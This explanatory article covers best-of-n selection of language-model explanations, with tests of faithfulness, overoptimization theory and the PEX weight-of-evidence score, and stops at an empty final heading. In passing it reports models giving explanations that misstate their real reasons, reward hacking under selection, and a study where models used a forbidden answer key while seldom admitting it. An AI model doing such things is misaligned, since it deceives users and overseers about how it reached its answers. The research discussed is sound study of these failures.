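# Sampling and ranking a model's explanations: what choosing the best of n does to consistency and faithfulness

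## What sampling and ranking explanations involves

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Someone who asks twice for an explanation of the same answer will often get two different ones. In best-of-n selection, a developer draws n explanations from the model, scores each one and shows the user the one with the highest score. Generating ten explanations takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and it raises the score of the explanation shown. Whether that explanation is also a truer account of how the model reached its answer depends on what the score measures. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can yet measure how true such an account is.

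### Why one answer has many explanations

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole explanation is the product of these steps. For an explanation e of m words, given a question q and an answer a, Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, use the chain rule of probability:

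P(e | q, a) = P(e₁ | q, a) × P(e₂ | q, a, e₁) × … × P(eₘ | q, a, e₁, …, eₘ₋₁)

Given a question and answer, the model assigns a probability to every text it could write as an explanation, and these probabilities form the explanation distribution. One reason can be worded in thousands of ways, so each wording may be unlikely even if the model gives that reason often.

Sampling means picking each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the picks are. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the more likely token's share rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.7 and falls to 76% at 1.2. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of picking the most likely token approaches 100%. Zhao and Daumé drew 40 explanations per answer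 at a temperature of 1.0 and, for diversity, 40 more at 1.2. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, drew five at 0.7 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

Some of the variation is only wording. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had models match clients with financial advisors and name the three client features that most influenced each choice. When the models named features in their own words, about 93% of the three positions held different text after a repeat query. When they had to pick from a fixed list, about 24% did. The 24% can include features that only swapped places, but it doesn't include paraphrases. The study ran its models at temperature zero, which should remove sampling randomness. However, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From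 Plausible to Actionable* that the same model can still return different outputs for identical inputs.

### The procedure

Zhao and Daumé worked on telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and the task makes a convenient example. Suppose a model reads this invented review and classifies it as deceptive:

> My husband and I loved the Lakeview Grand Hotel in Chicago! The staff were wonderful and everything was perfect. We will be back!

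Selection then runs as follows.

1. Fix the question q ("Is this review truthful or deceptive?") and the answer a ("deceptive").
2. Put both into a prompt that requests the reasons, and draw n explanations.
3. Give each explanation a score.
4. Keep the explanation with the highest score and discard the others.

With n = 3, the draws might be these (also invented):

- **Missing detail:** "The review praises everything but describes nothing, not even the room."
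- **Hotel name:** "The review gives the hotel's full name and city, so the writer never stayed there."
- **Positive tone:** "The review uses very positive language."

A person scoring the explanations out of ten for persuasiveness might give the one about missing detail an eight, the one about positive tone a five and the one about the hotel name a three. Another scorer could rank the same explanations differently. Scorers can only choose from the explanations the model wrote, even if a more accurate one was possible.

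The scorer can be a person, a formula, a filter trained on human verdicts, or a reward model. A reward model is a second model trained on pairs of responses in which someone has marked one as better. It gives each new response a score, which is higher for the kind of text the markers preferred. It can rank thousands of explanations without anyone reading them, but it can also learn to favor whatever swayed the markers, including a confident style.

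Ranked samples can also serve as training data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected, making the preferred text likelier and the rejected one less likely relative to a frozen copy of the original model. For hotel reviews, Zhao and Daumé took such pairs from the top and bottom tenths of their ranked explanations, while Admoni and colleagues paired the best of five with the worst. The developer does the repeated sampling during training, so the model afterwards needs to generate only one explanation for each user.

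### Explanations before and after the answer

In the hotel example, the model answers first and explains later, so its explanation is post-hoc. A model can also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, call these two orders predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict.

The word "deceptive" was already in the prompt when the model began writing each hotel explanation, and the scorer chose among the explanations afterward, so the chosen explanation cannot have caused the answer. At best, it accurately describes how the model reached that answer. Siegel and colleagues therefore separate explanatory faithfulness, which is about whether the text reflects the model's decision-making, from causal faithfulness, which also requires that the answer depend on the text. Only reasoning that comes before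 the answer can meet that requirement.

A model's answer may not depend on its explanation, even when the explanation comes first. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrate one way to check. A model works out 3! as 1×2×3 and answers 6. A tester changes the written product to 8 and requests the final answer again. If the model still answers 6, the written reasoning did not determine the answer. Even when the answer depends on the text, Siegel and colleagues warn that a model might come to use words in ways a human reader would not recognise.

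Selection also comes in two forms. Selection with the answer fixed is the procedure above, in which every candidate explains the same answer. Joint selection ranks whole responses, reasoning and answer together. Suppose the model samples ten chains of thought about the hotel review, and six end in "deceptive" and four in "truthful". If the highest-scoring response is one of the four, the user gets a different answer from the majority's, along with different reasoning. A gain in accuracy can then be mistaken for better explanations. The scorer is also part of why the user got this answer, and the displayed reasoning omits that.

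Around 2022, researchers had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write several explanations and trained a filter on human judgements to pick the acceptable ones. In the same year, a Google team sampled many chains of thought for each question and returned the most common answer. Developers had also begun to rank responses with reward models, with early uses in tasks such as summarising text. In 2025, Zhao and Daumé ranked post-hoc explanations by how much more strongly each supports the given answer than the opposite one, and Admoni and colleagues ranked them by whether they draw on the same input words as the answer.

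### Consistency, faithfulness, plausibility and validity

Each of these four words names something a scorer might reward. To see how they differ, suppose a tester edits the hotel review. Deleting the hotel's name flips the model's answer to "truthful", while adding a description of the room and the breakfast changes nothing. The answer therefore depended on the name and not on the lack of detail.

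**Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reports what led the model to its answer. The hotel-name explanation does well here and the missing-detail explanation fails.

**Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader. The missing-detail explanation would persuade most people, while the hotel-name explanation would puzzle them. Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a medical explanation full of technical terms that convinces a layperson, though a doctor spots the flaw.

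**Validity** concerns whether the stated reasoning is factually and logically correct, regardless of what led the model to its answer. The review does name the hotel, but many real guests do that too, so it doesn't follow that the writer never stayed there. The hotel-name explanation is therefore invalid, though it is still faithful. When a model decides for a bad reason, a faithful explanation has to give that reason.

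**Consistency** is agreement between an explanation and the answer it explains, by some stated measure. Zhao and Daumé show that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, justified both "truthful" and "deceptive" as verdicts on a hotel review by pointing to the review's positive language. That explanation is true of the review but supports both answers equally well. They argue that a faithful explanation has to count against the opposite answer, which would make consistency a necessary condition of faithfulness. One objection is that if positive language really led the model to answer "deceptive", then mentioning it is accurate, even if the model would offer the same sentence in defence of "truthful".

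Separate scorers for plausibility, validity and consistency could therefore all rank the missing-detail explanation first, and the user would still have a wrong idea of how the model works.

Consistency is the hardest of the four to define because researchers measure it in so many ways. Admoni and colleagues note that a model can do well on the measure of Zhao and Daumé while its explanations depend on different input words than its answers do. *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses the word for agreement among final answers to different versions of the same problem, regardless of the explanations. Consistency can also mean that a model gives the same explanation each time. That is weak evidence of faithfulness because, as Pawar and colleagues observe, a model may repeat one ranking of factors while its output depends more on others. Some definitions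 of faithfulness include consistency. For example, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation "reflects and is consistent with" how the model generates answers.

### What faithfulness tests measure

Nobody can look up a model's true reasons and compare them with its explanation, so most tests of faithfulness change the input and record what happens to the output. Siegel and colleagues give an example with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given that four horses were pulling a carriage, the model assigned 75% probability to "neutral" for the claim that the horses were scrawny. With the word "joyous" inserted before "horses", it assigned 94% to "contradiction" and explained that joyous horses are not scrawny. The model passes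 the test because the inserted word changed its answer and its explanation mentions that word.

Parcalabescu and Frank deny that passing this sort of test shows faithfulness. They use the usual definition, that a faithful explanation represents the actual reasoning process behind the answer. A model could produce its answer by one internal process and its explanation by another, possibly with different parameters, and the two outputs could still agree. For example, "joyous" might influence the answer through one process and enter the explanation through the other. They argue that the test detects self-consistency, meaning agreement between the model's outputs, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Any pass is also provisional, since the next edit may reveal a contradiction.

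They support the argument with an experiment, running eight existing tests and a measure of their own on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The results varied widely by test. For the smallest Llama 2 model, on the same type of task as the horses example, between 1% and 65% of examples counted as faithful. Part of that spread comes from mixing tests of post-hoc explanations with tests of chains of thought, but the range was still 1% to 58% among the chain-of-thought tests alone. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored either 0% or 100% on every test of its chains of thought on that task, because its answers hardly respond to edits. Such disagreement shows that the tests do not all measure the same thing, but it can't show that none of them measures faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank need the argument about internal processes for that conclusion, and they apply it to their own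 measure too.

Siegel and colleagues reply that behaviour is evidence about reasoning. If a change to the input shifts the model's output, the tester has learned that the reasoning process depends on that part of the input in that context, and can check whether the explanation reflects this. Looking inside a model does not guarantee a better test either. They cite a method that used a model's internal activations to detect answers the model "knows" to be false, but later work found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

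Their own test also accounts for explanations that could pass by repeating the whole input, and so mentioning every word whether or not it mattered. They measure whether explanations mention inserted words more often when those words had more effect on the answer, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Llama 2 70B scored 0.41 on the sentence-pair task and only 0.08 on a set of common-sense questions, where its explanations repeated much of the input. In a later version of their paper, Parcalabescu and Frank still class this as a test of self-consistency.

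Much of the disagreement is about what "reasoning process" means. Tests from outside the model can at least partly measure faithfulness if the term means which parts of the input the answer depends on, but not if it means the internal computation. Both sides can agree that a failed test counts against an explanation. A scorer built on such a test is therefore useful for ranking, because it can filter out explanations that misstate what the answer depends on, although it can't establish that the one it keeps is faithful.

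Even the narrower reading has problems. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a model's output, so a changed answer may reflect the disturbance to the text more than the meaning of the edit. Siegel and colleagues tried to limit this by having a model filter out insertions that made no sense. Models have also continued to predict a text's sentiment after testers removed every word that expressed any. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues, including Siegel, instead judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, which is also a test of behaviour.

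*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tests faithfulness metrics by using edited models to pair faithful explanations with unfaithful ones, then counting how often a metric scores the faithful one higher. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), it is still unclear whether current metrics measure faithfulness, self-consistency or some narrower property.

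## The theory of keeping the best of n samples

Best-of-n selection changes how often each explanation reaches the user. The size of the change depends only on n and on how the explanations rank, whatever the scorer measures. Suppose the model writes n explanations of one answer independently, with the same prompt and settings, and let F(s) be the probability that any one of them scores s or lower. The best of the n scores s or lower only if all of them do, which has probability F(s)ⁿ. For a continuous score, where ties never happen, differentiating gives the density of the winning score:

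n · F(s)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(s)

Here f(s) is the density for a single explanation, so selection multiplies it by n·F(s)ⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, an explanation at the very top of the ranking becomes 16 times as likely to reach the user, one at the 90th percentile about three times as likely, and one at the median about 2,000 times less likely. Selection lowers the chances of every explanation below the 83rd percentile, which is roughly five in six.

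Scores can also tie or take only a few values. For a model with a finite number of possible outputs, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that an output e is selected with probability F(e)ⁿ − F⁻(e)ⁿ, where F(e) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than e and F⁻(e) is the chance that it scores lower. In the hotel example, a person scored three explanations for persuasiveness. Suppose the model gives the one about missing detail 10% of the time, the one about positive tone 60% and the one about the hotel's name 30%. Selection then changes their shares as follows.

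| Explanation | Score | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | 8 | 10% | 34% | 81% |
| Positive tone | 5 | 60% | 65% | 19% |
| Hotel name | 3 | 30% | 0.8% | 1 in 230 million |

The model's verdict depended on the hotel's name, so the faithful explanation is the one that mentions the name. Keeping the best of n samples selects this explanation less often as n grows, and it is already rare when n is four.

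### How much the score rises

The winner's expected percentile follows from the same density. If u is the percentile as a fraction between 0 and 1, its average is

∫₀¹ u · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du = n/(n + 1)

Beirami and colleagues explain this by counting. If the model generates one extra explanation, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to rank highest, so the extra one beats the best of the other n with probability 1/(n + 1). Ties reduce the selected explanation's advantage. In their example of a model with two equally likely outputs, the selected output wins at most 75% of comparisons with a new one, however large n is, if a tie counts as half a win.

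How far the best sample scores above the average depends on the shape of the score distribution as well as on the sample's percentile. The distribution is usually assumed to be normal (a bell curve), and the gains below are in standard deviations above the average score.

| n | Expected percentile | Expected gain in score | Gain per added sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67th | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 80th | 1.03 | 0.23 |
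| 8 | 89th | 1.42 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 94th | 1.77 | 0.04 |

Going from 8 samples to 16 doubles the compute and raises the expected maximum by about a third of a standard deviation. For very large n, the expected maximum approaches √(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this rate in its analysis of selection. Growth is so slow that doubling the gain from 16 samples takes roughly 3,000 samples.

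The standard deviation here is the spread in scores among explanations of one answer. If a model's explanations of an answer all score about the same, even a large n raises the best score little. A fixed scale also limits the best score, so once one explanation has scored ten out of ten, further samples can't raise it.

### Coverage

Sometimes the scorer only has to separate acceptable explanations from unacceptable ones. If a share p of the model's explanations is acceptable, the chance that n samples include at least one is

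1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Coverage is the probability that at least one of the n samples is acceptable, which is also the success rate of a scorer that never makes a mistake. If one explanation in ten is acceptable, 16 samples give 81% coverage and 29 give 95%. If one in a hundred is acceptable, reaching 95% takes 299 samples.

The formula holds for a single question, but applying it to the average p over many questions overestimates coverage. Suppose 76% of the explanations are acceptable for half the questions and none are for the other half. A developer who pools all the samples finds that 38% are acceptable and predicts coverage of 85% with four samples and over 99.9% with sixteen. The true figure is just under 50% in both cases, and more samples cannot raise it above 50%. The error is always an overestimate because (1 − p)ⁿ curves upward as a function of p, so questions with a low p add more failures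 than questions with a high p remove.

Questions with p = 0 are a realistic worry for faithfulness. If a model never mentions that a hotel's name influenced its verdict, its samples contain no faithful explanation to select. A developer can look for such cases by estimating p separately for each question, but can't tell from 40 samples without an acceptable explanation whether p is zero or 1%.

### When a better score means a more faithful explanation

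Most scorers measure something other than faithfulness, so the gain in faithfulness depends on how closely the two are related. Suppose that, among the model's explanations of one answer, score and faithfulness both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r. A correlation of 1 means that they rise together exactly, 0 that neither helps to predict the other, and a negative value that one tends to fall as the other rises. If the two are jointly normal, and S and T are the score and the faithfulness in standard deviations from their averages, then

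T = r·S + √(1 − r²)·Z

where Z is everything about faithfulness that the score misses. Z averages zero and is independent of S. Selection acts only on S, so it leaves the average of Z at zero, and the expected gain in faithfulness is r times the expected maximum. For n = 16:

- With r = 0.3, faithfulness rises by 0.53 standard deviations.
- With r = 0, it doesn't change.
- With r = −0.2, it falls by 0.35.

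The score rises by 1.77 standard deviations in all three cases, so a developer who watches only the score can't tell them apart.

Even in the favorable case, the gain of 0.53 is modest. It is less than the 0.56 that two samples would give with a scorer that measured faithfulness itself, and the selected explanation would still be less faithful than a single random one about 35% of the time. Improving the scorer is far more effective than drawing more samples. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the gain, while doubling it by sampling would again take roughly 3,000 explanations for each answer.

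A negative correlation could arise if a scorer rewards respectable reasons and the model's real reason is embarrassing. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) found a pattern of this kind. When a reward model picked the best of 16 whole responses, accuracy on maths problems rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using a forbidden answer key fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

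Whether selection improves faithfulness depends on how score and faithfulness correlate within a single question. Easy questions might produce explanations that are both high-scoring and faithful, while hard ones produce explanations that are neither. Pooling all the questions would then show a strong positive correlation, even if the scorer couldn't tell a faithful explanation of a given answer from an unfaithful one. Selection would gain nothing from that correlation, because it only compares explanations of the same answer.

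Nobody can measure r directly while researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness. But a developer can measure how well the score predicts success on a particular test, such as whether an explanation mentions the inserted words that changed the model's answer. If the score is related to faithfulness only through that test, r is the correlation between score and test multiplied by the correlation between test and faithfulness. If both are 0.5, r is 0.25.

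### The winner's curse

An explanation can win because it is good or because the scorer overrated it, and the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that at least one is overrated. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

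Suppose the average reader would give a model's explanations scores with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer has only one reader score them, and that reader's personal taste and carelessness add an error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The explanation this reader scores highest out of 16 will have an expected score of 7.5 from this reader but only 6.25 from the average reader, so half of the apparent improvement comes from the one reader's error.

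The developer can get a score that selection hasn't inflated by asking a second reader to score the winner, because that reader's errors didn't affect which sample won. Running the same reward model or formula again doesn't help, because it normally returns the same number for the same text, so the check has to come from a different scorer.

In this example the winner's true quality still rises with n, but half as fast as its score. The curse makes the winner look better than it is, but taking more samples is harmful only if the scorer's errors are concentrated among the explanations it ranks highest.

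### Distance from the original model

To compare different ways of optimizing for a score, researchers measure how far each one moves the model's outputs from their original distribution. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each output, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the outputs as they occur after selection. Since best-of-n multiplies the density at percentile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, the calculation is short:

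∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16 this comes to 1.84 nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

Many earlier papers treated this expression as exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper limit, which the true value approaches only if the model is unlikely to write the same output twice. With two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. A model will rarely repeat an explanation word for word, so the formula is close if every wording counts as a separate output, but it can be well above the true value if explanations that give the same reason count as one output. For the three reasons in the hotel example, the divergence at n = 16 is 1.49 nats.

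The divergence also limits how much any selection method can raise average quality. Aouad and colleagues show that if a quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no method that moves the distribution by K nats can raise its average by more than σ√(2K). For best-of-16, with a divergence of 1.84 nats, the limit is 1.92 standard deviations. Best-of-16 reaches 1.77 when the scorer measures the quality perfectly, so a more elaborate method with the same divergence could add at most about 0.15.

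### Overoptimization

Suppose an explanation's faithfulness equals its score percentile as a fraction (0.7 at the 70th percentile) up to the 95th percentile, but the top 5% are polished fabrications with a faithfulness of zero. The expected faithfulness of the highest-scoring of n samples is n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. It starts at 0.45 for a single sample, peaks at 0.62 for four and drops to 0.39 for sixteen. Over all the model's explanations, score and faithfulness have a correlation of 0.73, which would reassure most developers. Given that correlation, the bell-curve model would predict a large gain from 16 samples, but the user would be better off with one, which is more faithful on average.

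This is overoptimization, also known as reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained other reward models on its labels, then optimized for the trained models' scores. The gold score at first rose with the square root of the divergence, then levelled off and fell. This happened with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to earn higher scores, but reinforcement learning needed a larger divergence to reach the same stage. Larger language models gained less from the optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount.

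Khalaf and colleagues prove that the true quality of the best-of-n sample can change direction at most once as n grows. It can therefore keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. They call their theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows steady improvement. The outcome depends on how true quality varies with the score, especially near the top of the score range.

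Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how the best n depends on the scorer's accuracy. They bound the gap between the quality a developer could hope for and the quality of the selected response. Without constants and logarithms, the bound is

C/n + ε·√n

where ε is the scorer's typical error on the model's ordinary responses and C measures how rare good responses are. If a share p of responses is acceptable and all of those are equally good, C is 1/p. The C/n part shrinks as n grows because a good response becomes more likely to turn up. The other part grows because the samples reach further into unusual responses, where the scorer may be badly wrong even if its average error is small. The n that balances the two is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the scorer's error justifies about 1.6 times as many samples. This is a worst-case result. Huang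 and colleagues construct problems in which the gap does grow with √n, but a particular scorer can do much better.

Their experiments show how much the scorer matters. They had Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answer school maths problems and kept the best of 8,192 responses. Compared with a single response, accuracy was 5.6% lower when the scorer was the weakest of four reward models and 13.1% higher when it was the strongest.

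More training data for the reward model postpones the decline, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model, then looked for the n, up to 8,192, that gave the best true reward. Their theory predicts that this peak reward should grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%. The prediction fitted the results closely, although a plain logarithm did nearly as well for their smallest reward model. The exact form is therefore uncertain, but both would mean steeply diminishing returns.

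### Selecting less aggressively

The simplest remedy for overoptimization is a smaller n. Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for choosing n, HedgeTune, takes a sample of outputs with both their ordinary scores and their true ones. It converts the ordinary scores to percentiles and solves for the n at which expected true quality stops rising. In the example with 5% fabrications, that n is 3.9, so the developer would draw four samples. For helpfulness, the true scores might come from a judge too expensive to use more than once. For faithfulness, they would have to come from one of the disputed tests, and the chosen n would be right only for whatever that test measures.

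Soft best-of-n considers all n samples but doesn't always choose the one with the top score. It picks an explanation with score s with probability proportional to e^(λs). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and at very high values of λ it becomes ordinary best-of-n. With λ = 0.5, the three hotel explanations, which scored 8, 5 and 3, would be chosen 77%, 17% and 6% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses whose scores were accurate except in the top 5%, where true quality fell as the score rose. With a well-chosen λ, soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onward. They also tried a version in which the number of samples is drawn from a Poisson distribution. For evenly spread scores, its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest that could produce the same gain in score.

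Other remedies lower the score of any response whose score may be wrong, an approach known as pessimism. Huang and colleagues give each response a weight that rises in proportion to its score above a threshold, then accept or reject responses at random according to those weights. A separate setting controls how cautious the method is, so n can be as large as the compute budget allows. They prove that quality then never drops below a guaranteed level. In their experiments, the method helped most with weak scorers. With the weakest reward model on the school maths problems, it turned the loss of 5.6% into a gain of 0.9%, but with the strongest it did slightly worse than ordinary best-of-n (12.4% against 13.1%). Many of their differences were not statistically significant.

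In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate the uncertainty separately for each response. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When the network predicts badly, the response is probably unlike those the reward model can judge, so they subtract a penalty from the response's score. They tested this with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512, on school maths problems (GSM8K) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

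| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on the maths problems. On the reasoning tasks, which were unlike the data Yu and colleagues used to train the network, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best. Choosing typical responses is safe when a model is usually right, but it may favour unfaithful explanations. If a model's explanations usually leave out its real reason, the rare ones that give it would be marked down as unusual.

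These experiments measured whether answers were correct or how a larger reward model rated them, not faithfulness, so they show how selection fails but not the n at which it would fail for explanations. The remedies can't help if the score is unrelated or opposed to faithfulness from the start. Khalaf and colleagues note that when a score is always at odds with true quality, the best policy is to leave the original distribution unchanged, which means showing the user a single sample without selection.

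### What selection costs

Best-of-n generates and scores n explanations for each question. The model can generate them in parallel, so the user doesn't have to wait 16 times as long for the best of 16, but the developer still pays for all of them. Human scorers would have to read 16 explanations for every one the user sees, which is practical for research or for collecting training data but rarely for a live service.

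If the developer knows what score is good enough, sampling until an explanation reaches it takes fewer draws than best-of-n. The average is 1/w draws, where w is the share of explanations that qualify. In the hotel example, 10% score an eight, so the model needs ten draws on average and always ends with the explanation about missing detail. Best-of-16 uses more draws and finds that explanation only 81% of the time. However, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n achieves a better score for the same divergence from the original model. The developer also has to cap the number of draws, because for some answers no explanation will qualify.

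Training on ranked samples moves the expense to the beginning. Let g be the cost of generating one explanation and c the cost of scoring it. Suppose the developer ranks k samples for each of m training questions and then spends t on the training itself. Afterwards each question costs only g, where best-of-n would cost n(g + c). Training becomes cheaper once the number of questions exceeds

(k·m·(g + c) + t) / (n·(g + c) − g)

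Ferreira and colleagues compared best-of-16 with direct preference optimization on ten ranked samples for each of 3,000 maths questions, which gives realistic numbers for the calculation. If scoring and training took no computation, the break-even point would be 30,000/15, or 2,000 questions. But in training, the model and its frozen copy both have to process each pair of texts. By a common rule of thumb, one training pass through 3,000 pairs takes about as much computation as 24,000 generations, which raises the break-even point to 3,600 questions. If scoring an explanation takes as much computation as writing it, the break-even point drops to about 2,700, because best-of-16 has more scoring to do for every question. A service with thousands of users would pass any of these numbers quickly. Against best-of-4, if scoring takes no computation, the break-even point would be 18,000 questions.

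These figures compare compute, on the assumption that both methods give equally good results. A trained model may not score as well on new questions as best-of-16 would. Changing the scorer also requires retraining the model, whereas with best-of-n the developer can switch scorers at any time.

Training on ranked samples doesn't avoid overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies direct preference optimization and similar methods, which need no separate reward model. The researchers used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality and found that quality rises and then falls as the trained model moves away from the original. The curve d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β are constants, fitted their results well. Earlier researchers had found the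 same form for reinforcement learning with a reward model.

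## Ranking by how strongly an explanation supports the answer

Zhao and Daumé use the model's own probabilities to measure how strongly an explanation supports the model's answer over the opposite answer. They call this measure prediction-explanation consistency (PEX). It needs no human raters or reward model, but developers can't use it with models that return only text, because it requires access to the model's probabilities.

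### Weight of evidence

PEX adapts a measure that British codebreakers used in the Second World War. In *Weight of Evidence* (1985), the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, derives it from a few requirements. The weight that evidence E lends to a hypothesis H should depend only on how probable E would be if H were true and how probable it would be if H were false. The final probability of H should depend only on that weight and on the initial probability. It follows that the weight must rise with the ratio of the two probabilities of E. If the weights of successive pieces of evidence also have to add up, the weight must be the logarithm of that ratio:

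W(H : E) = log [ P(E | H) / P(E | not H) ]

The odds of a hypothesis H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing the evidence equal the log-odds before it plus the weight of evidence. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, give the example of a doctor who knows that a fever roughly doubles the odds of flu. The fever's weight of evidence is then about log 2, or 0.69 in natural logarithms, however common flu is that month.

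Alvarez-Melis and colleagues used weights of evidence to explain the predictions of classifiers. They argue that people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another, and that a ratio of two probabilities makes the same kind of contrast. Their evidence is part of the input, such as a patient's fever, whereas PEX applies the same formula to text that the model writes after it has answered.

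### The PEX measure

Let a be the model's answer to a question q, and let ¬a be the opposite answer. The PEX score of an explanation e is

C(e) = log [ P(e | q, a) / P(e | q, ¬a) ]

To compute the top probability in the hotel example, a developer gives the model the review, the verdict "deceptive" and a request for reasons, then computes the probability of e. The bottom probability comes from the same prompt with the verdict changed to "truthful". An explanation scores zero if the model is equally likely to write it for either verdict.

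The experiments use a different form, because Zhao and Daumé consider the probability of a whole text less reliable than the probability of a one-word verdict, and it also depends on the text's length. By Bayes' rule,

P(e | q, a) = P(a | q, e) × P(e | q) / P(a | q)

Dividing this by the same expression for ¬a cancels P(e | q) and leaves

C(e) = log [ P(a | q, e) / P(¬a | q, e) ] − log [ P(a | q) / P(¬a | q) ]

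The first term is the log-odds of the answer with the explanation in the prompt, and the second is the log-odds without it. For the first term, Zhao and Daumé insert the explanation after the review, under the label "Analysis", and compare the probabilities of the two verdicts. They call the resulting score adjusted PEX. It equals the original score only if the model's probabilities follow Bayes' rule across prompts, which is not guaranteed in a language model.

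Suppose the model gives odds of 3 to 1 that the Lakeview Grand review is deceptive. The three explanations might change those odds as follows (the figures are invented).

| Explanation in the prompt | Odds of "deceptive" | Probability | Adjusted PEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 1 | 75% | – |
| Missing detail | 9 to 1 | 90% | log(9/3) = +1.10 |
| Positive tone | 3 to 1 | 75% | log(3/3) = 0 |
| Hotel name | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | log(1.5/3) = −0.69 |

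All three scores subtract the same log 3, because the odds without an explanation depend only on the review. The subtraction therefore doesn't change which explanation scores highest. Best-of-n selection with PEX picks the explanation that leaves the model most confident in its answer, and a developer who only needs that explanation can skip the subtracted term.

The second term does matter when a developer compares scores across questions or sets a threshold. If another review starts at 19 to 1, an explanation that leaves the odds at 9 to 1 scores −0.75, although the same final odds gave a score of +1.10 above. Zhao and Daumé call an explanation inconsistent if it scores below 0 and consistent if it scores above 2. If the odds start at 3 to 1, an explanation must raise them to about 22 to 1 to score 2.

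They cite both Good and Alvarez-Melis et al. for the threshold of 2. But Alvarez-Melis et al. mention it only as Good's rule of thumb for which pieces of evidence are worth displaying to a user. Its meaning also depends on the base of the logarithm. A value of 2 is a 7.4-fold change in the odds with natural logarithms, but a hundredfold change in Turing's unit, the ban, which uses base 10.

When a question has only two possible answers, the alternative to compare against is obvious. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues warn that when there are a thousand, comparing one answer with all the others together is unlikely to be useful, and they instead rule out groups of alternatives in stages. Zhao and Daumé leave questions with more than two answers to future work.

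### How consistent the explanations were

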